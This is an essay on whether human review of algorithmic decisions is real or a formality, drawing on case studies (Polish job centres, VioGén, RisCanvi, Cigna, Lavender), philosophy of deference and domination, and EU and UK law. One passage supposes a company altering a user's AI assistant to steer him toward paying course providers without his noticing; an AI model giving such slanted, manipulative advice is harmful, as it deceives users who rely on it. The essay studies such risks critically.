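From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Roughly a third were put in the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

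Counsellors agreed with the profiles so often even though they didn't think the profiles were good. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider the profiles in detail. Interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Anyone who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded every change.

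Approving the profile was therefore largely a formality, but the counsellors still had considerable influence. Nearly half (49.3 percent) had changed at least one profile. More importantly, they shaped the score before it appeared by choosing 16 of the 24 answers from fixed lists that the unemployed person wasn't supposed to see. The software filled in the other eight from its own records.

The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem seemed to be having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills for another who was dirty. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

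Under the 2025 classification, each of those 16 answers could be a real query, so the process was closer to involved interaction than its override rate suggests. A later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. This discretion didn't necessarily help the unemployed, who couldn't check which answers the counsellor had entered and had no right to appeal against the profile. Researchers could have measured the discretion by showing several counsellors the same recorded interview and comparing the resulting profiles.

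The national figure also does not show differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others its profile was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it. Automation bias alone would poorly explain why staff who distrusted the algorithm still left its results unchanged.

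### Two Spanish systems with 95 percent agreement

VioGén is a Spanish police system that estimates the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. Officers record whether each of 35 risk indicators is present, and the software returns one of five risk levels, which determines what protection the police give the woman. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers left the level unchanged in 95 percent of cases. It concludes that officers are delegating their agency to the system.

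The figure can't support that conclusion. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. If they disagreed with 10 percent of the levels and thought half of those were too high, they could change only the other half, and the records would show 95 percent unchanged. When the system places a woman at the highest level, the officer can't change it at all.

In one passage, Eticas also writes that 95 percent of *officers* chose not to change the score, which is a different claim. Polish counsellors left more than 99 percent of profiles unchanged, yet almost half of the counsellors had changed at least one. The VioGén figure comes from a study published in 2014, and the police have used a newer questionnaire since 2019.

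The audit mentions that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't make cases clearer, so if someone confirmed and measured this change, it would be evidence that approval was becoming a formality.

Checking what happened to the women afterwards wouldn't be enough to show whether the officers' decisions were right. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and the police protect her successfully, she isn't harmed, and the decision looks like a false alarm.

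Comparing cases near a cut-off would be more useful. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a score of 21.886 separated low from medium risk. Officers couldn't lower the risk level, so all women just above the cut-off would be treated as at least medium risk. If officers raised the level for only 5 percent of the women just below it, the flip rate at the cut-off would be 95 percentage points.

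Outsiders can't easily do this. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Published evaluations have been fairly positive, but critics cited in The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) object that the evaluators work on the tool with the government. The 95 percent figure is consistent with both purely formal decisions and justified agreement, so it can't establish either.

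Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and about a hundred staff known as validators check its risk levels. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' conclusion matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This is his estimate rather than a published count.

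Data from 2014 give some idea of how accurate the ratings that validators reviewed were. RisCanvi had rated 77 percent of the people who later reoffended as medium or high risk, along with 43 percent of those who didn't. Of all the people it flagged, 82 percent didn't reoffend. These figures imply that about 11 percent of inmates reoffended, so out of 1,000 inmates, the tool would have flagged about 383 who didn't reoffend and missed about 25 who did. Validators who agreed with it 95 percent of the time would have changed only 50 of the 1,000 ratings, so they could have corrected at most about one in eight of these 408 cases.

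Most of the 408 ratings may not have been mistakes. A flagged inmate had an 18 percent chance of reoffending, compared with 11 percent for inmates in general. Someone can be at higher risk and still never commit another crime, and a validator can't know in advance who will reoffend. The two sets of figures also come from different years, and the department changed the tool in between.

Some evidence suggests that agreeing with RisCanvi is justified. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied it, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested a machine-learning version of the tool with participants who included professionals. The study's 2022 preprint reports that algorithmic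 support systematically made people's predictions more accurate. This is evidence that people can benefit from such a tool, but it doesn't show that the validators assess each case.

A better test would use a known flaw in the tool. Euronews (2024) reports that an audit by the firm Dribia, using data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" but did find that RisCanvi failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. Validators who were using their own judgement should have raised the risk level for these inmates more often than for others. The department could check this in its records.

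### Reviewers who do override

American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score that estimates the risk of releasing him. They don't have to follow it, and many don't. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required such scores in bail decisions. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

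These judges were clearly making decisions, but not necessarily good ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of that 90 percent chose which recommendations to override no better than chance, much like the second office in the example. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, because nobody can observe it.

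*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews research on many kinds of algorithms and likewise finds that people usually choose the wrong recommendations to override. But predictive accuracy may be too narrow a standard for judges. A judge might release a defendant so that he can keep his job, despite a slightly higher risk that he will miss a court date, and that wouldn't be an error of prediction. The pretrial studies are evidence that the judges' decisions weren't purely formal, but they don't show that the overrides were justified.

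Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the county's screening tool scores the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Staff then decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some incorrect inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores. This tested staff much as deliberately planted errors would have.

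Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova analysed these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Approving everything or overriding at random would not have produced this result, so staff must have been using other information about the families. Green treats the result as an exception to the general pattern. It is also some of the best field evidence that human review can work, because the researchers could compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

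A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), covered four years of decisions. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. Their effect on predictive accuracy was less clear, so the study is stronger evidence that they changed the results than that they improved them in every respect.

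### Seconds per case

Review times can sometimes show that no real assessment took place. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, describes how the American health insurer used software to find claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

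Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Because that figure is an average, the doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully, but if they had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, they would have had no time for the other 99. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine care and took place after treatment, so it didn't prevent anyone from being treated. That affects how much harm the process did, but the signatures were still a formality, even though many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules.

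The figures for Israeli target lists are similar in kind but come from testimony. *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of the same name that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Sources said they typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

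If that account is accurate, the reviewers could catch one kind of error and almost no others. They would have rejected a woman the system had marked by mistake, but approved a man who merely shared a militant's name or was using a militant's old phone. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Twenty seconds might be enough for an officer who had already studied the target for weeks, but the sources described nothing like that. Their testimony suggests that the review was a formality, though logs of what the officers opened and rejected would be stronger evidence.

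### Candidates whose applications nobody reads

One process can combine real review with rubber-stamping. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In a case study, a manager concentrates on candidates marked green, looks at some marked amber, and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them.

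A single override rate can hide the fact that a manager scrutinises only the candidates the software favours. Suppose the software marks 20 of 100 candidates green, 30 amber and 50 red, and recommends interviewing only the green ones. The manager reads the 20 green applications closely, turns down ten of them, and follows the software's recommendation on the other 80. Her override rate of 10 percent looks respectable, but every override went against a candidate the software had favoured, and a good candidate wrongly marked red had no chance of an interview. An employer would notice the problem only by calculating the rate separately for each colour, or by planting a few strong applications among the red ones.

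The ICO gives no override rates and bases its finding on what employers could show about how their managers worked. This is reasonable evidence that human review was a formality for low-scoring candidates and real for at least some of the others. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely, which leaves no human review to measure.

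Reviewing cases unevenly isn't always unfair to the people affected. A benefits office could let officers approve grants at a glance and use the time saved to read every refusal. Most approvals would be rubber stamps, but an applicant like Felix would get the officer's full attention.

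## Whether deferring to a better adviser is a loss, and who answers for the result

Suppose an independent audit finds that the benefits system decides claims correctly more often than any officer. Ben signs Felix's refusal unread, and the refusal happens to be correct, like nearly all the others he signs. Felix may still feel that the agency owed him something more, but it isn't obvious what. If Ana had read his claim carefully, he would have received the same letter later, and the risk of a mistake would have been slightly higher.

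### The case that nothing is lost

People often hand over decisions without feeling diminished. A patient who chooses a surgeon doesn't also choose where to cut, and someone who is bad with money makes a good financial decision by hiring a good accountant. One view is that choosing whom to trust is itself an exercise of agency, and that for people with little time or expertise it may be the most useful one.

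Raz, whose conditions for autonomy apply to whole lives, also asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that an authority is normally legitimate if people would probably better follow their existing reasons for action by accepting its directives than by working things out themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out three further ideas in the theory. First, the authority should rely on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For a benefits officer, these are the rules and the facts of the claim, not the vendor's wish to look efficient. Second, the authority's directive replaces those reasons in the person's thinking instead of being weighed alongside them, which Raz calls preemption. Third, the independence condition requires that getting the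 right answer on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself.

When an officer disagrees with a clearly more accurate system and knows nothing else about the case, she will usually do better to follow it, even though such preemption sounds like giving up her judgement. Second-guessing a better adviser helps only if she can tell when the adviser is wrong.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff rejected this kind of deference because he thought rational people have a duty to act on their own moral assessment every time. On his view, obeying someone just because they said so is always a failure of autonomy. Raz replied that insisting on one's own judgement can be immoral if it leads one to act worse. An officer who trusts her instincts over a more accurate system makes more mistakes, and those mistakes harm applicants. She could instead study the audit, decide to follow the system on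 the questions it handles well, and review that decision every year. She would then have used her judgement, though not on each file. Ben may have done this, or he may never have thought about it.

This doesn't give the system a right to be obeyed. Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objected to Raz that an investor might do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, yet wouldn't be answerable to the adviser for ignoring them. The objection matters for governments, which claim that people must obey them. It barely weakens the case for following AI advice, which requires only that deferring is sensible.

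### What happens when people have the last word

In many experiments, people who could overrule an AI system did worse than the system alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

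| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI | 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse (171 results) |

AI usually helped people, but in the average experiment the stronger party did better alone than the two did together. In the 2024 analysis, this depended heavily on which party was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the arrangements.

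Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. An AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, while people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI's advice. The AI again scored 73 percent at classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its advice. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, though the pooled data can't prove it.

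The losses were in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a benefits officer does. In tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

The 2024 figures describe systems that are now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis behind them found no overall effect in either direction in its studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis suggests that this was not a sign of the problem disappearing, but it has its own weaknesses. Few of its studies tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

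In a trial with 50 American physicians, most of what a language model could have contributed to the physicians' answers was lost. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could use the model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those with only conventional resources scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

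People may do badly in these experiments because they get no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Typically, participants had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Where people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the combination was 0.31 worse than the better party alone. Where they got both, it was 0.30 better, but this estimate is uncertain and could be zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the result. A benefits officer who never learns what became of her refusals is, like most of these participants, working without feedback.

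Other evidence suggests that people can add to what an AI system does alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. So people often know something the system doesn't, but letting one person make the final decision is a poor way to use that knowledge.

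If a system is clearly better than its reviewers, and the reviewers get no feedback, the evidence favours deferring to it on questions with a right answer. These experiments cover only tasks that somebody could score, so they don't support deferring on every question.

### Grounds for trust

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) explains that, on Raz's theory, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. It isn't enough that the adviser is in fact better. Placani doubts that people can often meet this condition, partly because they may follow an authority in the hope of doing better without good grounds to believe that it is legitimate.

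Felix's AI assistant advised him to train as an electrician. The advice may be excellent, but he has no record of how similar advice turned out for others. He trusts the assistant mostly because it writes well and has been right about smaller things. A patient can't check a surgeon's judgement either, but surgeons need a licence, hospitals record their results, and other surgeons can give second opinions. So individuals don't have to do all the checking themselves, provided that someone competent does it and they would hear about a bad result.

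They also have to be able to stop relying on the adviser, as the officer who reviews the audit every year can. An agency that has lost the staff who could decide claims by hand has to keep relying on it, even if the audit turns out badly.

Preemption, in which a directive replaces someone's own reasons, makes sense only if the authority has already taken those reasons into account. With an AI system, that can be hard to establish. Suppose an officer finds Felix's hospital letter. If the system has already processed it, she would be counting it twice by overriding the refusal because of it. But she would lose the decisive fact by deferring if the system had failed to process the attachment. Cyr (2019), in *AI & Legitimate Authority*, identifies lack of transparency as a problem for applying preemption to algorithmic decision support. In this example, the officer can't tell how much of her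 own reasoning to set aside without knowing what the system has processed.

### Choices without a score

Raz's independence condition rules out deferring on some decisions, even to a better adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man towards better friendships than he would find himself, though it would still be better for him to choose his own friends. Choosing a present for one's parents is similar, because part of the point is that their child chose it.

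Felix's choice of trade is partly like this. An assistant may know more than he does about wages, the course's failure rate and rents in the new city, and he would be foolish to ignore it on those points. But it doesn't have better information than he does about how much he should mind leaving his sister. He could let it decide anyway and end up happy. Whether he would have lost something depends on how much it matters that people settle such questions themselves. Placani points out that there may be no common scale for comparing that with the benefit of better advice.

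The officer's value judgements are different because they aren't about her own life. When she decides whether caring for a sick parent is good cause for missing an appointment, she has no special claim that her own values should prevail. If a legislature had settled the question and the system applied its answer, her loss of discretion wouldn't reduce anyone's self-government. But if the system's answer becomes a rule that nobody adopted, the public does lose some self-government.

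### Good advice from someone who answers to nobody

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines *domination* as being exposed to someone's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but only because the master allows it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives the example of Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges nearly all her wishes. The law and customs of the time would let him refuse them, so Pettit thinks she isn't free.

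Even without the power to punish Felix, an adviser he is free to ignore can interfere with his choices, because Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference. The company behind Felix's assistant could change it to favour courses whose providers pay for placement, and he would probably not notice. Even if the company never does this, he gets good advice because the company chooses to give it. Improving the advice wouldn't change that, but independent inspection, a legal duty to put users' interests first, or an easy way to compare several assistants would.

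The company, rather than the software, dominates Felix, and domination comes in degrees. Felix can switch assistants more easily than Nora could leave her marriage. Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter, argue that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If they are right, an honest company with strong commercial reasons to stay honest reduces Felix's freedom only a little. Pettit would answer that Felix shouldn't have to depend on the company continuing to have those reasons. Pettit's argument is stronger for an applicant facing a benefits agency, because he has no other agency to go to.

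### What public decisions owe people

A private adviser needs Felix's trust, but a public agency can stop his income without it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that good results are not enough to make this kind of power legitimate. *Algocracy* is his term for government organised around algorithms that structure and limit what people can do within it. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand public decision-making for it to be legitimate, and that algocracy threatens legitimacy because growing reliance on algorithms reduces their scope for doing either.

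Danaher models his reasoning on David Estlund's argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If legitimacy depended only on good outcomes, a group that reliably produced better ones should rule. Most people resist this conclusion, which suggests they also care about procedure. Danaher thinks both matter. Caring only about outcomes could justify cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate, but respectful hearings are not enough if they reliably lead to disaster.

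The second premise is partly about complexity. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system puts products wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand its purpose but can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that government could become similarly hard to understand. He thinks citizens need more than to be told that a system picks out likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every technical detail.

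He accepts that such systems can be more accurate than officials, and possibly fairer if designers guard against bias. So he doesn't recommend simply blocking them, but he doubts that any single way of keeping people involved would solve the problem. Ben's signature wouldn't solve it, because it gives Felix neither a part in the decision nor an explanation.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, frames the requirement as publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power use their power legitimately and with proper authority. An agency with published rules, open audits and clear reasons might meet this standard better than one with two hundred officers whose thinking nobody can inspect. The publicity requirement is therefore a reason to demand explanations, but it only sometimes justifies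 requiring a human to decide.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes that opacity is the underlying problem. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or obligations, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those standards in the relevant sense, so critics would need a different argument. This may answer a complaint about the software itself, but a benefits agency has a director, who is subject to those standards like any other official. If she can't explain why her agency refused Felix, she has failed him, whether or not the standards also apply to the software.

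Many governments have endorsed a right to human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. The version it describes requires that a person with final authority be able to review important decisions made by AI. Whether people are morally entitled to such rights is a separate question from what the rights mean in law.

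The legal scholar Aziz Huq has doubts about the moral claim. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls his 2020 analysis the most systematic consideration of the possible justifications. Huq examined accuracy, people's interests in participating and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to third parties, and concluded that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a well-calibrated system gives many claims a 95 percent chance of being invalid, about 95 percent of them will be invalid.

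Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* defends the same alternative and adds that individual appeals to humans can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Twenty of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 12 win. A hundred of the correctly refused also appeal, and officers mistakenly grant 20 of those appeals. The officers have corrected 12 errors and made 20 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 58.

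Whether that is a bad result depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Twelve people got an income they were entitled to, and 20 got one they weren't entitled to. Someone who thinks it much worse to leave a family without money than to overpay another could reasonably keep the appeals. Calibration also doesn't give Felix what he wants, which is for someone to read his hospital letter. A system can be calibrated over thousands of claims and still miss that letter.

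### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Suppose Felix's refusal was wrong because the system never processed that letter. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can control and predict it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

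Everyone involved in Felix's case has some excuse. The developers never told the system to ignore hospital letters, the director relied on a favourable audit, and an officer who saw only a summary had no sign that anything was missing. But these excuses are weaker if someone chose to use a system whose failures nobody understood, because a person can be responsible for that earlier decision in the way that tracing requires.

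Blame is also only part of responsibility. Somebody should explain the mistake to Felix, pay what the agency owes him and prevent the same thing from happening again. An agency can accept these duties without finding a culprit, as employers often must when their staff cause harm. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) write that legal liability is meant to repair harm and deter people from causing it, and that both purposes still depend on humans. That explains why lawmakers want a human somewhere in the process, but not why that human should be the officer. Making her liable doesn't deter harm if, like Carla, she couldn't have acted differently.

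Putting a human at the end of a process often makes that person very easy to blame, which is the opposite of a gap in responsibility. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator takes the blame and the technology and its owners are protected. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open and the light on their panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it, not whether it had closed.

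Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for a process that would run much the same without the person in it. Such a process makes it likely that the person will be used to shield others from blame, because they may be liable for a result they don't control. However, an agency could run a quasi-automated process and openly accept every error as its own. Its officers would still have little to do, but nobody would use them as a shield.

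The crumple zone idea doesn't excuse every officer. It would be unfair to blame Carla for a refusal she couldn't override, but Ben could have looked for the error and didn't. An investigation that looked only at Carla or Ben would miss the attachments, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that blaming a human can allow a faulty system to stay in use.

They also argue that there is a trade-off between clear responsibility and clear explanation. If the officer answers twenty questions while the system works, the record shows more about how the system reached the refusal, but it becomes harder to tell whether her answers or its calculations caused a mistake. If she makes one choice at the end, everyone knows who made it but much less about what led to it. The name on a decision is then a poor guide to who could have prevented the error.

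### Whether an empty signature is still useful

A formal approval misleads people only when they mistake it for the real decision. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, which none has refused since 1708. This does little harm, because everyone knows that Parliament makes the law and nobody holds the monarch responsible for it.

It can even be useful as a reserve veto. Ben doesn't open files, but he would probably notice if the system recommended forty refusals in one morning, or refused someone for missing an appointment dated next year. This offers little protection, since it would catch a system that was malfunctioning badly but almost none of the ordinary mistakes. It also depends on Ben remembering what a normal morning looks like and being able to stop the process without asking permission.

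A name on the letter can also help Felix, if that person can reopen his file and change the result. If Ben can only read him the system's reasons over the phone, Felix has someone to complain to but no way to appeal. He might be better off with a letter that said the system had made the assessment, named the director as answerable for it, and told him who could reconsider it.

The agency's response to a mistake is good evidence of what the signature is for. If the agency pays Felix, finds out why the system missed his letter and searches for other applicants with unread attachments, the signature has given it a starting point for correcting the error. If it sends Ben on a training course and closes the complaint, the signature has mainly shifted the blame to him.

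### Disagreements about facts and about values

Suppose research proved that the system makes fewer mistakes than officers on every kind of claim, and that officers' overrides do more harm than good even after years of feedback. People who want officers to review claims because officers catch errors should then change their minds. Pettit could accept the research and still ask who can alter the system and who can stop them, and Danaher could still say that applicants must be able to understand and challenge how the agency decides.

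If the research instead found that trained officers improved the results, the argument for deference would fail by its own standard, because obeying the system would no longer help people follow their reasons better. Other questions of fact are whether appeals add errors, whether feedback makes reviewers better, whether users can detect slanted advice, and whether an officer in Carla's position could have acted differently. How much risk to her job she should have accepted is not a question of fact.

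Experiments can't establish how many overpayments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal, whether Felix should choose his own trade even if he chooses worse, or whether a correct refusal wrongs him if nobody can explain it. Researchers can ask applicants whether they felt respected, but their answers don't settle what the agency owes them.

Some claims that sound factual also depend on values. An auditor who reports that the system is 98 percent accurate has compared its answers with a list of correct ones. If some applicants in the audit had missed appointments to care for a sick parent, whoever wrote the list had to decide whether that was a good enough reason to miss one.

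## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

If Felix challenges the refusal of his benefit, a court may have to decide whether Ben's signature made it a human decision. Several laws treat decisions that software makes alone more strictly than decisions that a person makes with its help. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much the person must do for a decision to count as human.

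### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the loss of an income. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if national or EU law authorises them. The person must still have safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

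European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one click from Ben would take Felix's refusal outside Article 22, in guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018. An organisation can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

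Ana meets this standard. Ben considers no data, Carla has no authority in practice, and Eva has no influence on the result, although she doesn't know it. David is harder to place because he carefully considered everything on his screen, but the system had left facts out. The standard refers to all the relevant data, which suggests that the failure would be his agency's. That seems right, since the agency chose the system.

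Article 22 gives Felix fewer rights if an officer really decides his case. If Ana had refused him, the article wouldn't entitle him to a review by another person, and he would have to rely on the ordinary appeal.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed the banks, which made the decisions themselves.

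In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

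By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells risk scores to a benefits agency could be making decisions about Felix even though an officer signs each one. The Court looked at how strongly the result depends on the score, which is close to what the flip rate measures. But it didn't define "strongly", and the German court that referred the case had relied on something more like an agreement rate, since a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A bank could produce that pattern by following the score, or by looking at the same debts and reaching the same conclusion. Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off would help distinguish these explanations.

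Earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled directly on human review in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The company said a specialist team had investigated, and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court described the human involvement as little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. It also treated the assignment of rides and Ola's fraud scores as automated decisions.

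On paper, Uber's procedure involved two people, where many offices have one, but it failed because the company couldn't show what they contributed. Placing the burden of proof on the company is sensible, because a driver can't see its logs and so can't show that nobody read his file.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this part of it. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided they tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Felix's hospital letter is health data, so those restrictions would probably apply if the system had read it, but might not if the system had missed it.

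The Act also makes the regulators' idea law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Because most automated decisions are now lawful in Britain, an agency there gains less from a token reviewer than an agency in Germany does. But it can still avoid the safeguards for automated decisions if it can say that a person decided. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed that people made their decisions, including employers whose managers hardly looked at low-scoring candidates.

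### Oversight as a duty in the EU AI Act

A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, and having that oversight doesn't release anyone from the Act's other requirements. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

Article 14 covers the design of the system, and Article 26 covers its use.

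| Who | Main duties concerning oversight |
|---|---|
| Provider, such as the vendor of the benefits system | Design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system |
| Deployer, such as the benefits agency | Follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
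| Reviewer, such as the officer | None of their own under these articles |

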